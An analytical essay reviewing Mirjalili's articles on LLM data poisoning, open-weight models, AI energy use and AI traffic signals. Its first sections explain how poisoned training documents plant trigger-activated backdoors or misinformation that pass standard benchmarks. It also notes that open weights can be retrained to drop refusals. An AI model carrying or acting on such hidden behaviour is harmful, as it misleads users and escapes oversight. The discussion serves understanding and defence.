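Data poisoning means putting false or malicious examples into a model's training data so that it learns the wrong thing. Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, compares it to slipping a few rigged flashcards into a student's study pile. He distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model after training.

He divides the attacks into targeted ones, which change a model's answer to a particular query, and untargeted ones, which make the model worse in general. The most common targeted attack is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In his example, a model answers questions about a public figure normally but insults her when the question includes a rare code word. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the backdoor because they would never type the word.

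Topic steering needs no trigger. Attackers fill the web with pages making the same false claim, such as that lettuce cures cancer, and a model trained on those pages may repeat it. Mirjalili classes this as untargeted, even though the attacker wants a specific wrong answer to a specific question. Dividing attacks by whether they need a trigger would be clearer and more useful to defenders, because anyone who asks about lettuce can discover the false claim, while a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger.

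His main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Bigger models got more training data, as is normal, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250.

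Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the required percentage were fixed, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. So training on more data doesn't dilute this kind of attack, and a bigger dataset gives attackers more places to hide poisoned documents.

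However, gibberish is little more than a nuisance. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. Mirjalili mentions ChatGPT and Claude just before he gives the figure of 250, but leaves out the gibberish and the size of the models tested. His readers could easily conclude that 250 files are enough to corrupt ChatGPT, which goes well beyond what the study tested.

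The other study he cites is about medical misinformation, and the poisoning it describes needs no trigger. Researchers at New York University published the study in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics and replaced some of the text on them in the Pile, a public dataset for training language models, with convincing falsehoods written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They then trained models on the altered versions, first replacing 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material and then trying smaller and smaller amounts.

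Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the main finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 fake articles, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. If the increase is relative, it would mean a rise from, say, 20% of answers to about 21%. TechSpot instead reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, which is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate. Either way, the effect is modest. More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks.

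The New York researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which is 20 times as many for 20 times the data. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed hardly changes as the dataset grows. Both findings may be right, because a larger dataset contains more accurate information about vaccines but still nothing that contradicts a made-up trigger.

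### How fragile is AI?

Mirjalili concludes that AI is "far more fragile than it might appear". This is misleading about everyday use, because a model with a backdoor works normally for nearly everybody, but it is more reasonable about deliberate attacks. His article supports the claim about attacks unevenly. It names no attack that harmed users of a deployed model. PoisonGPT, another of his examples, was a demonstration by researchers. He also mentions a bug that exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and account data in March 2023, which had nothing to do with poisoning.

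Research since then has made the threat more credible without settling how serious it is. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that outsiders could plant text that would get through crawling and filtering on about 0.13% of web pages, a larger share of documents than Wikipedia contributes to one well-known training dataset. They also trained small models on planted opinions about rival companies. After ordinary instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the larger ones kept under 15%. By contrast, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that the poisoning survived clean later training and was stronger in larger models.

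NYU Langone, the medical centre where the misinformation study's team works, reports that a fact-checking system caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. The system compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, so it is much better suited to detecting false claims about vaccines than to detecting a hidden trigger.

The best-supported part of his conclusion is the phrase "than it might appear", because the usual tests didn't reveal the damage in the medical study. This is also a problem for his advice on military AI. A rival state that planted a backdoor in a weapon's software would want it to pass every test until war began. Mirjalili never connects the two articles, but "rigorously testing" AI weapons would have to include a search for deliberately hidden behaviour.

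## Open models, energy use and AI in public services

Searching a model's training data for poisoned documents requires access to the data, which most developers keep secret. Mirjalili objected to this secrecy in a 2024 article for The Conversation about Llama 3.1 405B, an LLM with 405 billion parameters that Meta had just released for anyone to download. He called the model the largest open model in history.

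Mirjalili objects to closed models such as ChatGPT because regulators can't audit them when the developer publishes neither the code nor the data, and because customers come to depend on a single supplier. Outsiders can check an open model for biases and security holes, and small organisations can build on it without paying for the training, which costs far more than they could afford.

He also concedes that open projects often have poor quality control and that criminals can adapt open models for their own purposes. To spread AI's benefits widely, he wants three "pillars": governance (rules for responsible use), accessibility (affordable computing power and tools) and openness (of data and algorithms).

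His argument about suppliers is a good one. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running the same version whatever the developer does next, and hosting firms can compete to run it more cheaply. The savings are less certain. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes of memory, which would take eleven AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most small businesses would have to rent the chips. But Meta released an 8-billion-parameter version at the same time, which needs 16 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop.

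### Open weights and open source

Mirjalili points out that Llama wasn't fully open, because Meta withheld the training data. This matters more than he suggests. Llama was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters, but an open-source model also comes with enough code and information about its data for others to study, change and rebuild it.

People disagree about how much information developers must release for an AI model to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires a detailed description of the training data but not always the data itself, some of which developers can't legally share. Critics argue that nobody can properly rebuild a model from a description.

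| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| A website or paid service | Test the model's answers, until the developer changes the model |
| The parameters | Also keep a fixed copy, retrain it and study how it works inside |
| The parameters, code and training data | Also search the data for poisoned or biased text, and try to rebuild the model |

Llama belongs in the middle row. Models in that row are open enough to support Mirjalili's points about cost and dependence on one supplier, but much of the scrutiny he hoped for requires a model in the bottom row.

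### Does an audit need a public release?

Outsiders with special access can audit a closed model. METR's staff assessed Anthropic's progress from inside the company, although Anthropic doesn't release its models' parameters. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has also let the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. A regulator with such powers could inspect training data that the public never sees, and so audit a model more thoroughly than anyone could audit Llama.

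The drawback of private access is that the company has to grant it. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, and a company is unlikely to give access to its harshest critics. With an open-weight model, a doctoral student can check the developer's claims without asking permission.

But a developer can't recall a model once its parameters are public, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. With a closed model, the developer can still block an abusive user or fix a flaw for everybody at once. So Mirjalili's pillars of governance and openness can conflict, and he doesn't say which should take priority. It would probably be better to give regulators access to every powerful model and to decide on public release according to how much damage each model could do.

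### Meta after Llama

Mirjalili had called Meta a pioneer of open-source AI, but the company soon began to mix open releases with proprietary ones, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Meta's most advanced model, Muse Spark, was proprietary. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of smaller open-weight models that can run on a laptop and were trained on Muse Spark's output. It also said it planned to release the parameters of Muse Spark 1.2.

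Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay with Glimmer, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. Mirjalili had made much the same case two years earlier. Because Llama was open, businesses that had built on it still had their copies, but they had no guarantee that Meta's next good model would be open too.

By December 2026 the best open-weight models came from China. Nolan had reported in August that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the best American ones. This largely bears out Mirjalili's hope that small organisations would get access to advanced AI, although the outcome didn't depend on Meta.

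Mirjalili doesn't appear to have written anything for general readers about DeepSeek, competition between the United States and China, or AI agents. It would be wrong to credit him with a view on these topics or on whether Australian businesses should use Chinese models.

### AI as an environmental remedy

In August 2024 Mirjalili and Ehsan Noroozinejad weighed AI's environmental benefits against its harms in *From climate change to landfill, AI promises to solve Earth's big environmental problems*. They say that Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its data centres by 40%, that a British company uses it to sort recycling, and that farmers can use it to spray less pesticide. The harms they list include AI's use of electricity and cooling water, and the mining and manufacturing needed for its hardware.

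They also mention harm from AI that works as intended. ExxonMobil partnered with Microsoft to extract more oil, and targeted advertising sells people more things. This may be the article's best point, because running the computers on solar power wouldn't help with either problem.

One weakness of the comparison is that most of the benefits come from small, specialised systems, while much of the worry about electricity concerns LLMs. A council can buy a camera that recognises plastic bottles without buying a chatbot, so the camera's benefits do little to justify the chatbot's electricity use. The 40% saving also applies only to cooling. If cooling took a tenth of a data centre's electricity, the saving would be 4% of the total.

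Two of the article's numbers are out of date. One is an estimate that ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy per query as a conventional Google search. MIT's *Generative AI's environmental impact* gives a figure of about five times, and newer estimates for chatbots are lower still. The IoA, a professional body for data analysts, cites Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, and the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query. In 2009, Google put a search at about 0.3 watt-hours. Searches have probably changed since then, but the "ten times" estimate is no longer safe to repeat.

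The other number is a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency could use over 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from 460 in 2022. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) This was near the top of the agency's range, which began at 620. According to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026), data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots* puts growth that year at 17%. At the same rate, data centres would use about 570 in 2026, so cryptocurrency would have to use more than 400 for the total to exceed 1,000.

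In April 2025 the agency projected that data centres alone would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. So the growth the two men warned about is real, but slower than their figure implied.

### A truck for one envelope

Mirjalili returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Your AI habit is wasting precious resources*, published in The Conversation. He compares using ChatGPT to polish a simple sentence with sending a large truck across the street to deliver one envelope, which works but is wasteful. He accepts that one small request won't change the planet, but says that millions of unnecessary ones add up. He advises using "the right amount of AI for the right task".

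This is a reasonable rule of thumb. The University of Michigan's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers Factsheet* reports that generative AI can use up to 33 times as much energy per task as software designed for that task.

The truck comparison is less helpful for judging absolute amounts of energy, because one option can use many times more than another and still waste very little. A truck that burns 30 litres of diesel per 100 km uses about 0.006 litres to cross a 20-metre street, which is roughly 60 watt-hours, or the energy used by 200 typical chatbot queries.

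Small requests appear to account for little of the electricity data centres use, even when added together. Knowable Magazine reports an estimate of 3.2 billion ChatGPT queries a day. At 0.3 watt-hours each, they would use 0.96 gigawatt-hours a day, or 0.35 terawatt-hours a year, which is about 0.07% of what data centres used in 2025. The University of Southampton's *Impacts of GenAI on the environment* gives a range of 0.3 to 3 watt-hours for a query to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. At the top of that range, the share would be about 0.7%. If half of those queries were pointless, giving them up would be a good habit but would barely reduce data centres' electricity use.

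In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley goes further and argues that individuals needn't worry. He calculates that an average prompt, including hardware and training, causes less than 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions, so 100 prompts a day would add less than 0.07%.

These calculations cover short text queries, but people increasingly use AI in other ways. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, describes an estimate by Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code. Couch estimated that his daily use equals 4,400 typical queries, or about the electricity a dishwasher uses for one load. By Masley's figures, that would be up to 3% of an American's emissions. This is still modest, but it is as much electricity as 440 people use if each asks a chatbot ten questions a day. Advice about wasteful AI use would do more good if it addressed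 agents, long videos and automated jobs before requests to polish sentences.

### Users, companies and grid planners

Much of the published advice is still aimed at individuals. In *AI is an energy and water hog*, Borenstein (2026) reports that Sasha Luccioni, an AI sustainability researcher, told the Associated Press that people can opt out of AI and needn't use it for everything. The Sentinel Colorado's version of the report also suggests shorter queries without polite words, though leaving out "please" probably saves very little. Çıtak (2026), in *Being friendly to your AI might be the least eco-friendly thing*, describes a United Nations University study that also recommends shorter prompts.

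Researchers at University College London tested the larger options for saving energy. Sustainable Brands' *Practical Changes Could Reduce AI Resource Use Up to 90%* reports that they cut energy use by an estimated 75% by shortening prompts and answers from 300 words to 150 and storing the model's numbers less precisely, a technique called quantization. For repetitive tasks such as translation, small specialised models saved over 90%.

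A ChatGPT user can shorten a prompt but can't quantize the model; OpenAI has to do that. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can quantize it itself, a benefit of open models that Mirjalili could have added to his 2024 list.

The researchers estimated that the 75% saving, applied to one kind of request across all of ChatGPT's users, would match the daily electricity use of 30,000 British homes, or 222 megawatt-hours. Data centres use about 6,000 times that amount every day.

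Companies also decide how much AI people use without choosing to. Live Science's *Using AI has an environmental impact* notes that some search engines generate an AI answer automatically, so a person who follows Mirjalili's advice and chooses an ordinary search may still get an answer from an LLM. It also reports that Google cut the energy used per prompt 33-fold in a year. Users could not have achieved that cut by using AI less, but data centres' total consumption kept rising.

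Under proposals in a policy paper published by the German Environment Ministry, platforms would have to let users choose the most energy-efficient suitable model as their default, with advanced reasoning turned off unless they ask for it. Data centres would have to publish independently audited figures. Mirjalili and Noroozinejad had called for standard ways to measure AI's environmental effects in 2024. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can tell which tools use the most energy.

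Where the electricity comes from matters as much as how much a query uses. By Southampton's figures, the same query causes about three times as much carbon dioxide in the United States as in Britain, so moving it to a British data centre would save as much as giving up two queries in three. Location affects water too, and the University of Michigan reports that two-thirds of American data centre construction since 2022 has been in regions short of water. Companies and grid planners choose the locations and electricity sources, often for decades at a time.

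Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, observes that well-informed people seem to contradict each other on this question. Their views are mostly compatible, since Masley can be right that a prompt's impact is trivial while the IEA is right that data centres are becoming a serious load on the grid.

Mirjalili's principle is most useful to organisations, which can apply it to millions of requests. *Sustainability*, the AI guidance from Britain's environment department (Defra), recommends using the smallest model that meets the need, using a simple script instead of AI where one will do, and reusing saved answers to repeated questions.

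### Traffic lights in Petrie

Choosing the right tool for a traffic light is harder because road users want different things from it. In *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*, Mirjalili (July 2026) discussed a plan by the City of Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, to install what it calls Australia's first AI-controlled signals. The site is the corner of Moreton Parade and Paper Avenue in Petrie, according to AfMA's *Australia to trial first AI-powered traffic lights* (2026). The council plans to move on to busier intersections if the trial succeeds.

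NRMA's *Could AI control traffic lights?* describes a $170,000 project with researchers from Queensland University of Technology, due to run from late 2026 until 2029. A camera sends images to an AI controller, which is meant to recognise cars, trucks, buses, cyclists and pedestrians and set the lights in real time.

Conventional Australian signals turn green in preset groups, called phases. The new hardware controls each movement through the intersection individually, according to GovTech Review's *City of Moreton Bay to pilot AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026). This should let the system combine any movements that don't conflict, such as a left turn and a crossing on the far side of the road, rather than follow a fixed sequence.

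Mirjalili compares a conventional signal to a kitchen timer with a few settings and the AI version to a referee. The timer comparison slightly understates what Sydney's existing system, SCATS, can do, since it already uses detectors in the road to adjust lights across the network. The camera mainly adds a view of people who aren't in vehicles. Road detectors miss pedestrians, and a crossing button doesn't show how many people are waiting.

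As evidence of the benefits, he cites a Pittsburgh pilot that cut travel time by 25%, waiting time by 40% and estimated emissions by over 20%. Switzer's *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, a republished version of his article, identifies the system as Surtrac. The pilot covered nine intersections, which could warn one another about approaching traffic. A single quiet intersection in Petrie has no others to exchange warnings with, so the trial could disappoint even if the technology is good.

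### Whose time counts?

Mirjalili is more interested in who gets priority at AI traffic lights than in speed. He describes a school crossing at 8:30 am, with a queue of cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children waiting to cross. Somebody has to decide who goes first, and he argues that this is a question of what kind of city people want. If cars always go first, more people will drive. For this reason, he calls the AI traffic light a "quiet urban planner".

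The decision can go wrong. Suppose 30 cars, each carrying one person, and 3 pedestrians arrive at an intersection at the same moment. The cars need 40 seconds to clear it and the pedestrians need 20 seconds to cross.

- If the pedestrians go first, 30 drivers wait 20 seconds each, which is 600 seconds in total.
- If the cars go first, 3 pedestrians wait 40 seconds each, which is 120 seconds in total.

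A controller that minimises total delay sends the cars first. Suppose ten more cars pull up just as the queue clears, and they need 15 seconds to pass. Letting the three pedestrians cross first would add 10 × 20 = 200 seconds of delay for the drivers, while making the pedestrians wait again would add 3 × 15 = 45 seconds. The controller therefore holds the pedestrians again, which brings their wait to 55 seconds. If small groups of cars keep coming, the pedestrians may never cross, even though the controller is correctly minimising total delay, as its designers specified.

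The designers could choose a different objective. If they gave each second of a pedestrian's time six times the weight of a driver's, the pedestrians' 120 seconds would count as 720 and the pedestrians would go first. Limiting anyone's wait to 45 seconds would also let them cross before the ten extra cars. Mirjalili knows this problem from his optimisation research, where the user also chooses what to score.

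His school crossing is one of the easier cases. Twenty children waiting 40 seconds each wait 800 seconds in total, which is more than the drivers' 600 even without any special weighting. Someone crossing alone in the middle of the afternoon, perhaps slowly, is more likely to lose out.

AI can also help pedestrians. AfMA describes a trial in the Sydney suburb of Manly in which smart cameras gave pedestrians more frequent or longer green signals when many were waiting. The state government says the trial reduced crossing on a flashing red signal by 34%. This supports Mirjalili's view that the priorities come from people rather than the technology.

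A government's choice of what to measure can decide how a trial is judged before anyone debates it. Man of Many reports that Moreton Bay will compare traffic flow, idle times and emissions before and after the trial. These measures mostly describe vehicles, though the stated aims include shorter waits for pedestrians.

South Australia is paying for its own AI traffic trials. *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money* (2026), from the state's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, says that it costs the economy over $33,000 when 5,000 motorists each wait 20 minutes. The calculation values a motorist's time at about $20 an hour and excludes pedestrians.

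### Hackers and fallbacks

Mirjalili also warns that hackers could cause jams or let traffic from two directions move at unsafe times. He cites American researchers who studied a network of 100 traffic lights and showed at real intersections that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing. Those were ordinary networked lights, so the risk comes more from the connection than from the AI. Such signal cabinets also contain a separate safety device that switches the lights to flashing red if conflicting directions both get a green. Gridlock is therefore a more realistic threat than a collision caused by two greens, as long as councils keep that device independent of the AI.

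As safeguards, he wants regular testing, a backup mode that returns the lights to fixed timing, and operators who can take over in an emergency. The backup probably matters most, since nobody will be watching every intersection when something fails. A safe default is much easier to design for traffic lights than for the weapons Mirjalili worried about in 2025.

He also says councils should decide their goals before buying the technology, and should tell the public what data they collect, how they test the system and who is responsible for it. Moreton Bay has only started to do this. Man of Many reports that the council confirmed it would pay continuing fees for the system but declined to discuss its industry partners beyond the signal company SWARCO.

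Mirjalili criticised the same dependence on a closed supplier in his Llama article. Without releasing any source code, the council could improve matters at the public intersection by publishing how much weight the controller gives a minute of a pedestrian's time compared with a minute of a driver's, and the longest wait it allows.
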